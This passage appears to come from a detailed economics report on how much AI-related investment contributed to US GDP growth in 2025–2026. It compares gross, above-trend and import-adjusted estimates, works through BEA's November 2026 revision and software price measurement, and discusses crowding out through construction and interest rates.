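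The tallies also leave out what households pay for AI. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. With about 130 million households, that is roughly $1 billion a year, far too little to affect GDP growth. Business subscriptions are worth more, but they mostly count as inputs to other products.

### Counting only spending above trend

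Another method counts only the part of a category that exceeds its earlier trend. It assumes that businesses would have kept buying ordinary computers and software at the old pace, and that the excess is due to AI.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses this method to estimate the data center buildout as a share of GDP. It extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer investment and attributes any investment above that trend to AI. It adds data center construction and its own estimate of networking equipment, but leaves out software. Since mid-2023, computer investment has moved closely with net imports of graphics processors and with Nvidia's sales to American customers, which supports the assumption that above-trend investment in hardware is due to AI.

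BEA's figures can illustrate the method for software. Its average contribution to growth from 2022 to 2024 was:

(0.32 + 0.16 + 0.15) ÷ 3 = 0.21 points

In the first half of 2025, software contributed 0.50 points to growth, so the excess was 0.29 points. All software accounted for 31% of growth in that half-year, and the excess alone accounted for 18%. Counting only the excess software, but still counting equipment in full, lowers AI's total share from 66% to 53%.

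The result depends on which years serve as the baseline. With 2022 alone, the excess falls to about 0.18 points, or 11% of growth. With 2023 and 2024, it rises to 0.34 points, or 21%. Each baseline has a defect, because software spending in 2022 may still have reflected the pandemic's shift to remote work, and by 2023 some of the spending was already on AI.

The method also gives odd results in weak quarters. Software contributed only 0.09 points in the third quarter of 2025, 0.12 below the trend, which by this method means AI software reduced growth. More likely, companies cut back on other software or had bought early, and a single quarter is too short for the method to work.

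Spending above trend also differs from spending on AI. Suppose a company cancels a $1 million database project and spends the money on AI software. Its AI spending rises by $1 million, but neither its total software spending nor GDP changes. The trend method correctly attributes no growth to this switch, which answers Bivens's objection about replaced investment. For the same reason, it would underestimate how much the company spends on AI.

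Panday and Gruenwald get very different results from the two approaches. They attribute 80% of the growth in private domestic demand (household consumption plus private fixed investment) in the first half of 2025 to all spending on data centers and related technology. Measured against the trend from 2011 to 2022, they find that the same kinds of spending made GDP only about half a percentage point larger in the second quarter of 2025. The two results are not directly comparable, because the half point appears to be the excess built up since 2022, and GDP also reflects trade, government spending and inventories. Still, half a point of extra GDP over more than two years is modest.

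Applying the trend method to software would lower Apollo's estimate only slightly. Ordinary software growth would contribute 0.21 annualized points, or about 0.16 points over three quarters. If Slok counted all software, subtracting that would reduce AI's contribution from 1.3 points to 1.14 and its share of growth from 65% to about 57%.

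## Software prices and the November 2026 revision

On 25 November 2026, six days after Apollo published its note, BEA raised the third-quarter growth estimate used in the note from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because of investment and consumer spending. Economists had expected 3.5%, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a report from the Chinese news service Cailian Press.

Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), BEA said this was primarily because of revised producer-price data, which it uses to adjust software investment for inflation. Much of the extra software investment therefore came from a new estimate of prices rather than new evidence that companies had spent more.

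The table shows the main changes, all at annualized rates.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Advance (October) | Second (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business investment | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Business investment in equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| GDP in current dollars | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Prices of everything US residents buy | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The revision raised real growth by 0.9 percentage points and current-dollar growth by 0.6. The other 0.3 points came from lower price estimates. BEA left its estimate of consumer price inflation unchanged at 2.1%, so the lower estimates must have been for other prices, and software is the obvious candidate.

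BEA also published its first estimate of third-quarter gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and other incomes instead of spending. Real gross domestic income grew 4.4%, close to the new GDP figure. But BEA adjusts it for inflation with the GDP price index, so a lower price index raises both measures. Gross domestic income supports the new estimate of dollars spent, but it is not independent evidence about prices.

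On 26 November President Trump called the advance figure "fake", said the revision corrected a "massive, and purposeful error", and demanded an investigation of BEA. The economist Justin Wolfers, who writes Platypus Economics, considers the revision routine. In *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, Wolfers (2026) points out that BEA had labeled the October figure an advance estimate.

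### How a lower price index raises real investment

Suppose businesses spent $100 billion on software in the second quarter and $102 billion in the third. BEA first believes that prices did not change. It sets the price index at 100 in both quarters, and the calculation is:

real investment = $102 billion ÷ 1.00 = $102 billion

Real investment grew 2% in the quarter, or 8.2% annualized. New data then show that software prices fell 2%, so BEA lowers the third-quarter index to 98:

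real investment = $102 billion ÷ 0.98 = $104.1 billion

The revised growth rate is 4.1% for the quarter, or 17.4% annualized. Businesses spent the same $102 billion in both versions, but a 2% change in the price index more than doubled the growth rate.

Only the change in the index between quarters matters for growth. If BEA had lowered the index by 2% in both quarters, real investment would have been higher in each and growth would have stayed at 2%.

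The actual revision to software was probably about as large as in this example. 牛 reports that investment in intellectual property grew at an annualized rate of 13.6%, with software contributing 8.9 percentage points and R&D 3.7. R&D grew 7.5% in the advance estimate. If that rate still holds, a contribution of 3.7 points means R&D makes up about half of the category. Software makes up a little less than half, because the category also includes films, books and music. Software investment must then have grown by 18–20%, about twice the 9.6% in the advance estimate.

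### Adjusting prices for quality

The producer-price data come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which regularly asks businesses what they charge for specific products. For many products, price changes are simple to measure. BLS's *Producer Price Indexes* (2026) reports that diesel prices rose 24.1% in August 2026. A gallon of diesel in August was much the same as a gallon in July, so the whole increase was a price change.

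Price changes are harder to measure for a server, because next year's model will be faster. As long as a manufacturer keeps selling the same model, BLS can compare its price from month to month. When a new model replaces it, statisticians have to work out how much of the price difference is due to better quality and how much is inflation.

If the two models are on sale at the same time, statisticians can treat the gap between their prices as the value of the improvement. They can also ask the manufacturer how much the improvement added to its costs. A third method, hedonic regression, uses the prices and features of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. A simple version for servers would be:

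log(price) = a + b × log(speed) + c × log(memory) + period effect

The coefficients *b* and *c* measure how much the price rises with speed and memory. The period effect is the quality-adjusted price change, which is the change that remains when speed and memory are held constant.

Suppose a company bought servers last year for $10,000 each and buys faster ones this year for $12,000 each. If a regression values the extra speed at $4,000, the new model would have cost $14,000 at last year's prices. Its quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen 14%, although the invoice price has risen 20%.

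The company's real investment is then $12 million ÷ 0.857, or $14 million, up 40% from last year. Without the quality adjustment, real investment would not have grown, because the company bought the same number of servers. BEA has used quality-adjusted computer prices since the 1980s, when it developed an index with IBM.

### Why fast-changing products are difficult

These methods work best when products change slowly. If manufacturers replace a model every year, statisticians have few months to follow its price. Sellers may also discount the old model heavily just before the new one arrives, so the gap between the two prices exaggerates the improvement. A regression based on last year's servers cannot value a feature that none of them had.

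The quality of software is also hard to measure. A server's speed and memory are listed on its specification sheet, but no comparable numbers describe how useful an accounting program is. Many companies rent software by subscription, and the supplier can change the product every few weeks without changing its name or price.

Suppose a supplier adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the monthly fee from $20 to $26. If the assistant is worth $6 a month to customers, the quality-adjusted price has not changed and real spending has risen 30%. If customers have no use for it, the 30% increase is all inflation. Most cases will be somewhere in between, and customers who have to buy the whole package don't reveal what they would have paid for the assistant alone.

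Software that a company writes for itself has no selling price, and a program written for a single client has no earlier version to compare it with. Statisticians therefore rely partly on the cost of producing such software, which is mostly programmers' pay. This method misses gains in productivity. If AI coding tools let a team write two payroll systems in the time it used to need for one, and its pay stays the same, an index based on pay shows no fall in price. Measured real investment also stays the same, although the company gets twice as much software.

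Missed improvements of this kind make prices look too high and real investment too low. Statisticians can also make the opposite error by giving too much credit for features that buyers don't value.

### Apollo's share after the revision

With third-quarter growth at 4.3%, the annualized rates for the first three quarters of 2026 are 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%. They compound to 2.24%, up from 2.02% when Slok wrote. If AI investment still contributed 1.3 points, its share of growth falls to:

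1.3 ÷ 2.24 = 58%

BEA's August figure for first-quarter growth, 2.1%, would give cumulative growth of 2.14% and a share of 61%. The fall update revised that figure to 2.5%, so 58% is the better result.

But AI's contribution should rise too, because Slok's estimate includes software. If software makes up 3% of GDP and its annualized growth rose from 9.6% to 18–20%, its annualized contribution to GDP growth rose by 0.25 to 0.3 points. This is consistent with the 0.3 points that lower prices added to real GDP growth. The cumulative increase is 0.06 to 0.08 points.

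The revision to total business investment sets an upper limit. Business investment is 14% of GDP, so revising its annualized growth from 12.7% to 16.1% added about 0.48 percentage points to annualized GDP growth, or 0.12 cumulative points.

| AI investment's contribution | Cumulative points | Share of 2.24% growth |
|---|---|---|
| As in Apollo's note | 1.30 | 58% |
| With the estimated software revision | 1.36–1.38 | 61% |
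| With the whole revision to business investment | 1.42 | 63% |

AI's share of growth therefore fell even on the most generous count. To keep its share unchanged, AI investment would have had to contribute about 64% of the 0.9-point revision, or 0.58 points, which is more than all business investment contributed. Consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of GDP, contributed roughly 0.28 points. IANS reports that higher estimates for medicines, fuel, and computer software and accessories led the increase in consumer spending on goods. Software that households buy counts as consumption, so it does not belong in Apollo's total.

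Slok's 1.3 points is a rounded figure, so the 58% could be anywhere from 56% to 60%. That rounding matters about as much as the software revision.

### What the revision means for estimates led by software

Brown attributed the revision partly to stronger business investment "fueled by the AI buildout and software investment". That description is too strong for software, because the revised prices raise real investment in payroll and accounting programs as well as in AI tools. If all software is counted as AI, the whole increase appears as a larger contribution from AI. An estimate based on dollar purchases of AI software would have needed little change.

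An error in software prices affects AI's share of growth less than its contribution, because it changes GDP growth too. Suppose quality-adjusted software prices are falling five percentage points a year faster than the official index shows. Real software investment would then be growing about five points faster. That would add 0.11 points over three quarters to both AI's contribution of 1.3 points and GDP growth of 2.24%, raising AI's share from 58% to 60%.

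A lower price index for imported servers raises real investment, but if the same correction applies to import prices, it raises real imports by a similar amount and GDP hardly changes. Most software investment has no matching import, so a correction to its price passes almost fully into GDP. Of the two categories that led Slok's estimate, software is therefore where price measurement matters more for total growth.

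### Revisions still to come

BEA will publish its third estimate for the quarter in late December, and its annual update in the fall of 2027 will probably revise growth for all three quarters Apollo used. Each 0.1-point change in one quarter's annualized growth moves Apollo's share by about 0.6 percentage points if AI's contribution stays the same. A half-point revision, which is close to the average revision between the advance and third estimates, would change the share from 58% to 55% or 61%.

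Revisions to software investment can go in either direction. BEA lowered its estimate of growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 partly because of weaker software investment, based on new data from the Census Bureau's quarterly survey of service companies, according to a BEA news release. That survey measures companies' revenue, so the downward revision came from a lower estimate of dollars spent, unlike the November 2026 revision.

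Growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 will also change the calculation. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reported that the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model put it at an annualized 2.9% as of 25 November. If that proves right and Slok moves the three-quarter window forward by one quarter, cumulative growth over the window will be about 2.34%. AI investment would then have to contribute 1.5 percentage points, instead of 1.3, to account for 65% of it.

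## Estimates that subtract imported equipment

Slok's 1.3-point estimate is a gross contribution, so it includes servers and chips made in other countries. Several economists have estimated the net contribution, which leaves that equipment out. Their estimates for single quarters range from about −0.6 to 0.7 points at an annualized rate, well below most of the gross estimates.

### Why GDP subtracts imports

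When an American company buys a server made in Mexico, BEA counts the server as investment, then subtracts the same amount as an import, because GDP covers only domestic production. The two entries cancel, so the server adds nothing to US GDP.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, and $75 million of that pays for imported servers.

| Entry in the accounts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment | +$100 million |
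| Imports | −$75 million |
| GDP | +$25 million |

The $25 million covers what Americans produced, such as the building, the wiring and the dealers' margins on the servers. If the company doubles its spending the next year and the import share stays the same, the gross contribution to growth is $100 million and the net contribution is $25 million.

The subtraction doesn't mean that imports harm growth. If the company cancels the project, imports fall by $75 million but investment falls by $100 million, so GDP is $25 million lower. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) describes AI investment as holding back US growth, because analysts at the Russian firm Eyler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026. That figure leaves out the investment entry for the same equipment,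 which offsets the imports.

### How much of the equipment comes from abroad

AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reported by Axios. Computer hardware was about half of this, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. A tally that subtracts only computers therefore misses many of the imports that go into a data center, though some of the electrical equipment was presumably used for other purposes.

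American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and plants in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the dollar value of server imports nearly doubled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, with Mexico and Vietnam the main suppliers. Imports of computers and parts were worth more than half of all US investment in information processing equipment. That category includes more than computers, so the import share for computers alone is probably higher.

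Exports offset some of these imports. Knightley reports that US imports of technology products tripled in two years to $60 billion a month by mid-2026, while exports rose from $9 billion to $17 billion. Most net estimates therefore subtract only the amount by which imports exceed exports.

### Net estimates for 2025

Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from investment in information processing equipment and software. For the first quarter of 2025, this cut the contribution to GDP growth from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contributions for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points.

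The import subtraction was largest in the first quarter because computer imports grew at an annualized rate of 236%, more than twice as fast as investment in computers. Import growth slowed to 47% in the second quarter and 24% in the third, below the growth of investment in both quarters.

Carpinelli and colleagues put the average net contribution at around 20% of growth over the nine months, but their quarterly figures average 0.37 points, or 15% of average growth of 2.5%. For the first half alone, the average is 0.45 points, or 28% of growth. They also cite calculations by Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, that gave similar results for that half-year. Without subtracting imports, Evercore ISI got a share of 70%, close to the 66% calculated from BEA's own contribution figures for equipment and software.

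Bloomberg Economics also subtracted imports and got about one point for the first half of 2025, more than twice as much. Economists who subtract imports can still differ by half a point, depending on which investment and imports they count.

### The Federal Reserve economists' estimates

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) gives the most fully documented method. The three Federal Reserve Board economists add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and peripherals. They then add the contribution of net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, which is negative when net imports grow.

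They calculate each contribution in the usual way, from a component's share of GDP and its growth, with a small correction for compounding. When GDP grows 2.1%, the correction for the entire economy is less than 0.02 percentage points.

They count only part of the trade in computers, because households buy some of the imported machines and BEA's trade figures do not show who the buyer was. They estimate the business share from broader categories:

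weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

If the country imported $120 billion of capital goods and $80 billion of consumer goods, the weight would be 60%, and the method would subtract 60% of the growth in computer imports. The consumer goods include clothes and toys, so the weight is a poor measure of the share of imported computers that businesses buy. That share is probably larger during a data center boom, so the method probably subtracts too little.

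Axios reported these results from the method, at annualized rates:

| Quarter | Gross contribution | Net imports of computers | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 0.75 points | −0.61 points | 0.14 points |
| Q1 2026 | 1.18 points | −0.45 points | 0.73 points |

The 0.73 points for the first quarter of 2026 is already a net figure, because the economists' total includes trade. Adding 0.45 gives 1.18 points, a believable gross figure, since Bove's broader categories contributed 1.52 points in the same quarter.

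When the economists published their note, BEA estimated that GDP grew 0.5% and 2.1% in those two quarters. AI's net share of growth was therefore 28% and then 35%, compared with gross shares of 150% and 56%.

The drag from AI imports does not always show up in total imports. BEA (2026) reported that total US imports fell in the fourth quarter of 2025, the quarter in which net imports of computers took 0.61 points off growth. Imports of other products must have fallen by more than computer imports rose.

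### A negative estimate for the same quarter

TD Securities, the investment banking arm of Canada's TD Bank, estimated that AI lowered growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 by close to 0.6 points, according to TMGM's *US GDP*. The Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI raised growth by 0.14 points in the same quarter.

The two estimates barely differ on investment. TD Securities calculated that private fixed investment would have fallen 1.3% without AI instead of rising 2.6%. Private fixed investment is about 18% of GDP, so the 3.9-point difference equals 0.7 points of GDP growth, close to the Federal Reserve economists' 0.75. To reach its net figure of −0.6 points, TD Securities must have subtracted about 1.3 points for imports, about twice the 0.61 that the Federal Reserve economists subtracted.

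Most of the gap could arise because TD Securities subtracted imports of semiconductors as well as computers, while the Federal Reserve economists used their weight to scale down the import figure. If the weight was about 60%, their import drag before weighting would have been 1.0 points, leaving 0.3 points for semiconductors.

### Estimates of the usual yearly boost

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.2 percentage points to US growth in 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Goldman also expects annualized spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise from more than $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later. The increase is about 1.4% of GDP, so the forecasts imply that only about a seventh of the extra spending will appear as GDP growth.

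Goldman expects AI to add 4.3 points to the growth of business investment, not counting semiconductors. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so this would add about 0.6 points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. Under Goldman's forecast, imports would offset about two-thirds of that contribution.

Goldman also gives a higher figure, 0.6 points after subtracting imports, as its view of what AI investment really adds. This figure includes semiconductor investment, which Goldman considers undercounted in official statistics. The 0.2 is closer to what BEA's published figures would show.

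Other forecasters have published similarly low numbers. *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026) reports that the team of Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, estimates a boost of about 0.1 points from AI spending of about $600 billion a year. Pantheon Macroeconomics puts the direct boost at around 0.2 points, because much of the spending goes to imports and some technology spending is unrelated to AI.

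Knightley's net share of 36%, down from 44% before subtracting imports, implies a higher figure. Growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.1% on the figures available at the time, so imports subtracted less than 0.2 percentage points from it. The monthly trade deficit in computers and semiconductors had risen from $20 billion to more than $40 billion in two years, an increase of about 0.4% of GDP per year.

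The drag is smaller in Knightley's estimate partly because he adjusted the trade figures for the rising prices of electronic components. Some adjustment is clearly necessary, since computer prices rose at an annualized rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 after falling for decades (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). But if component prices rise faster than the price index for finished servers, Knightley's method understates the growth of real imports and therefore overstates AI's contribution.

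### The third quarter of 2026

Net exports took 3.21 points off annualized growth in the third quarter of 2026, as 牛 reports from BEA's second estimate. Imports accounted for about 2.6 of those points and falling exports for the rest. Without net exports, growth would have been 7.5% instead of 4.3%.

That drag was unusually large. BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) gave −0.22, −0.37 and −1.01 points for the three preceding quarters, before the fall revision. According to Baker, the inflation-adjusted trade deficit reached $1,320 billion at an annual rate in the advance estimate. That was slightly below the record from early 2025, when companies stocked up ahead of tariffs.

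If Eyler's estimate of 1.5 points is right, AI equipment accounted for more than half of the import drag, although the analysts found that it made up only 28% of imports. Both can be true because a category's contribution to the drag depends on how fast its imports grow as well as on their size.

On Econbrowser, Menzie Chinn compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. After the November revision, the investment added about as much to GDP growth as the imports subtracted, so AI's net contribution was close to zero. Eyler's estimate for imports, about 1.5 annualized points in the third quarter, supports this. Computers and software contributed the same amount if each makes up 3% of GDP and software grew at a revised rate of about 19%.

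Chinn left out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work, so the net contribution was probably somewhat above zero. The revision had raised imports as well as investment. Chinn notes that the goods deficit widened again in October, from $135.1 billion to $149.5 billion, and that imports of capital goods rose, so trade may subtract a good deal from fourth-quarter growth too.

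### Equipment that arrives before businesses install it

A net contribution close to zero is plausible for hardware but odd for a total that includes software, which is mostly produced domestically. One explanation is that equipment can be imported in one quarter and installed in the next. For example, a distributor might import $75 million of servers in September and store them until a cloud company buys and installs them in November.

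| Entry | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | −$75 million | 0 |
| Inventories | +$75 million | −$75 million |
| Equipment investment | 0 | +$75 million |
| GDP | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment investment minus imports | −$75 million | +$75 million |

GDP is correct in both quarters because the change in inventories balances the accounts, but the usual net estimates leave out inventories. In this example, they would show AI subtracting $75 million from GDP in one quarter and adding $75 million in the next, although the servers added nothing in either.

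Something like this probably happened in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), by the economist James Hamilton, attributes most of the difference between second- and third-quarter growth in the advance estimate to inventories. Marketplace's *Imports and inventories are rising. Does that mean the economy is strong?* (2026) reports that data centers were behind recent increases in both imports and inventories. Imports rose 3.4% in August. Kommersant reports that a 15% tariff on polysilicon products such as ingots and wafers was due to take effect on 4 December, which gave buyers a reason to buy early.

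No one has published a figure for how much of the increase in inventories was AI equipment. If much of it was, Chinn's near-zero result understates AI's net contribution in the third quarter, and a similar calculation for a later quarter will overstate the contribution in that quarter.

Averaging over several quarters removes most of the problem. The Federal Reserve economists estimated net contributions of 0.14 and 0.73 percentage points, which average 0.44, or about a third of average growth in those two quarters.

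### Chips and design work that the statistics may miss

Averaging does not help if the accounts never record the investment. BEA treats most chips as parts for other products. Suppose a cloud company imports $10 million of AI chips and puts them into its own servers. If BEA subtracts the chips as imports but counts them as parts instead of investment, recorded GDP falls by $10 million, although the purchase should not change GDP.

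Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statistical agencies may misclassify AI servers this way, and Goldman's comment about undercounted semiconductor investment points to a similar problem. Such misclassification would make negative estimates like TD Securities' more likely. It would also make measured GDP too low, so the error would affect total growth as well as AI's share.

The work of American chip designers is harder to trace. Suppose the $75 million of imported servers in the first example contain Nvidia chips that cost the server maker $40 million, and a factory in Taiwan charged Nvidia $10 million to make them. Nvidia keeps $30 million, which covers design work in the United States and profit.

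If the accounts treat that $30 million as an American export, the data center adds $55 million to GDP ($25 million of local work plus $30 million for the chips' design). A tally that subtracts the servers but leaves out the design income shows only $25 million. If a company records this income in a foreign subsidiary, GDP may not include it. Carpinelli and colleagues raise this possibility but do not estimate how much is missing.

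A partial check is to count what American technology industries produce instead of what businesses buy. An industry's value added is its sales minus the inputs it bought from others, so the total excludes imported servers. On this basis, technology industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or nearly 40% of growth in the half-year. The spending method, after subtracting imports, gave 28%.

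Some of the difference may come from chip design and other domestic work that the spending method misses. But more than half of the second-quarter contribution came from computer systems design, an industry that also builds payroll systems and websites. The check suggests that the net estimates are somewhat low, but it doesn't show that the gross estimates are right.

### The estimates on one basis

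The table below shows annualized contributions in percentage points. The shares are based on the growth rates BEA reported when each estimate appeared. The gross figure for Carpinelli and colleagues comes from BEA's contributions table, and the gross figures for TD Securities and Goldman come from the calculations above.

| Estimate | Period | Gross | Imports | Net | Net share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
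| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1–Q3 2025 | 0.79 | −0.42 | 0.37 | 15% |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 | 28% |
| TD Securities | Q4 2025 | 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.6 | Negative |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to Q2 2026 | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 36% |
| Chinn | Q3 2026 | – | – | About 0 | About 0% |
| Goldman Sachs, without semiconductors | 2027 forecast | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | – |

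The estimates differ more on imports than on gross contributions. For the fourth quarter of 2025, differences in the import figures account for nearly all of the 0.7-point disagreement.

### A net version of Apollo's figure

Slok did not publish a net figure. A rough estimate requires three assumptions.

Apollo's 1.3 points can be divided between software and hardware using software's share of the growth in spending. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, reports that between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, yearly real spending rose by $260 billion for information processing equipment and $240 billion for software, so software was 48% of the increase. Software's share of the two categories' combined contribution to GDP growth was 47% in BEA's data for the first half of 2025. At these shares, software accounts for about 0.6 of Apollo's 1.3 points and hardware for about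 0.7, if data center buildings are small enough to ignore.

The estimate also assumes that 80% of the additional hardware was imported and that all the software was domestic. The 80% figure is a guess, though it fits the evidence that most of this equipment is imported. Treating software as domestic probably causes little error, since Knightley finds that US exports and imports of computer services are nearly equal.

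net contribution = 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.74 points

That is 37% of the 2.02% growth in Apollo's window. Annualized, it is about 1.0 points, compared with 1.7 before subtracting imports.

The next table varies the two least certain assumptions. Each cell gives the net contribution over three quarters and its share of 2.02% growth.

| Software's part of the 1.3 points | 60% of hardware imported | 80% imported | 100% imported |
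|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.70 (35%) | 0.50 (25%) | 0.30 (15%) |
| 0.6 points | 0.88 (44%) | 0.74 (37%) | 0.60 (30%) |
| 0.8 points | 1.00 (50%) | 0.90 (45%) | 0.80 (40%) |

The split between software and hardware affects the net estimate at least as much as the import share does. If 0.1 percentage points counted as hardware were instead data center buildings, the net contribution would rise by 0.08 points, because local workers and suppliers do most of the construction.

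Applying other economists' import adjustments to Apollo's 1.3 points gives shares of growth both above and below 37%. Soto and colleagues found that imports offset 55% of the gross contribution over the two quarters they measured. The same proportion would reduce Apollo's figure to 0.59 points, or 29% of growth. Knightley's adjustment removes only 18%, which would leave 1.06 points, or 53% of growth.

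The November revision hardly changes the central estimate. It raises software's contribution by about 0.07 points and cumulative growth to 2.24%, which makes the net contribution 0.81 points, or 36% of growth. This estimate still assumes that businesses installed the hardware in the same quarter they imported it. Subtracting everything that arrived at the ports would give a lower number, especially for the third quarter, but would also subtract equipment that was still in warehouses.

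### Which figure to use

The case for the gross figure is that it measures demand. A company that buys $100 million of equipment has to finance all of it, wherever the servers come from, and Slok was writing for investors who lend to such companies. Subtracting imports can also make a strong economy look weak. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* noted that the Atlanta Fed's model put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at only 1.4% because net exports were subtracting 1.3 points. Private domestic demand, which includes spending on imports, was on track to grow 2.9%.

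The case for the net figure is that GDP measures domestic production. The wages and profits from making a server in Mexico go mostly to people outside the United States, though some of the money goes to American chip designers. Furman's earlier 92% was a gross figure, but *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) also treats most of the investment as imported.

An imported server adds zero to GDP if the accounts record the investment and the import at the same time, so AI investment cannot reduce GDP through imports alone. It could if imported servers replaced American ones, but Chinn notes that these imports have few domestic substitutes. TD Securities' estimate of −0.6 is therefore better evidence of timing gaps and missing chips than of AI shrinking the economy. TD Securities argued that growth would have been weaker without the AI boom.

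The main problem with the 65% share is that it divides a gross contribution, which includes imported equipment, by GDP growth, which excludes all imports, including those in consumption, government spending and other investment. A consistent gross share would divide AI investment's contribution by growth in everything Americans bought, including foreign products. Net exports subtracted a cumulative total of about 1.15 points from growth in the first three quarters of 2026, if the fall revision left the earlier trade figures roughly unchanged. Adding this back to 2.24% growth gives 3.39%. AI's gross contribution after the revision, about 1.37 points, is 40% of that.

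The gross share, calculated consistently, is 40%, close to the net share of 36%. Most of the gap between these figures and Apollo's 65% therefore comes from mixing gross and net measures, and much less comes from the choice to count demand or production.

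## Simulations of the economy without the AI boom

Subtracting imports removes foreign-made equipment from a tally of AI's contribution to growth, but the result still assumes that the rest of the economy would have been the same without AI spending. Testing that assumption requires a counterfactual. In a 2025 interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Jason Furman could only guess at the net effect of the lower imports, interest rates and share prices expected without the boom.

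In November 2026 he published a simulation using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. In the simulation, AI raised GDP by about 0.6%, with roughly half of that coming from the stock market.

### Workers, materials and electricity

An electrician's work on a data center adds nothing to GDP if it replaces equally valuable work on a warehouse. Furman reports that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. Factory construction fell 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13%. Private investment other than data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

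In the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, despite the AI boom. This is mainly because housing investment has fallen as a share of GDP.

If AI had caused all of this weakness, the buildout might have lowered GDP. Other private investment fell by 0.7% of GDP, about half the increase in data center spending that Furman attributes to the boom. But most of the new spending goes to imported equipment, which does not add to GDP, while buildings are mostly domestic work.

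AI probably caused only part of the weakness in other investment. In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens blames weak business investment on uncertainty about tariffs, deportations and the Federal Reserve's independence, and on upward pressure on interest rates from the 2025 budget law. Horwich notes that the Federal Reserve had already raised interest rates to fight inflation, which discourages home building.

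Construction employment also suggests that data centers did not simply take workers from other projects. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, reports that construction employment has risen since late 2022, in total and as a share of the workforce, with the largest gains in the trades that data centers need. Smith was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had cited flat nonresidential construction spending to argue that the boom creates few jobs. Construction workers' real wages have also risen, which makes other buildings more expensive.

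Data centers also raise costs for households. Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research argues that higher electricity bills in parts of the Midwest and Southeast leave people with less to spend on other things (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*). In June 2026 Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25%, citing the cost of memory and storage, which data centers also need.

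### Interest rates and credit

When attractive new investments appear, either people have to save more or businesses and households have to postpone less profitable projects, including some homes, offices and factories. An article in The International Economy explains that a rise in the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, leads them to do so.

AI companies borrowed less when they could pay for data centers out of their own cash. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that in 2026 the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. The effect on credit markets is therefore probably stronger now than when Furman made his guess.

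Companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.36 trillion of bonds in the United States in the first seven months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). Over the previous 12 months, private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. Yardeni Research argues that this competition for investors' money has pushed up interest rates on government debt.

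Some of the pressure comes from loans rather than bonds. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls explain in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* that private lenders often charge AI borrowers a floating rate. Swapping those loans into fixed-rate debt adds to the long-term interest-rate risk investors must hold. According to BNN Bloomberg (2026), Ramaswamy estimated that such swaps had the same effect in one quarter as an extra $50 billion of ten-year debt. For comparison, the US Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes over a year, or about $135 billion a quarter.

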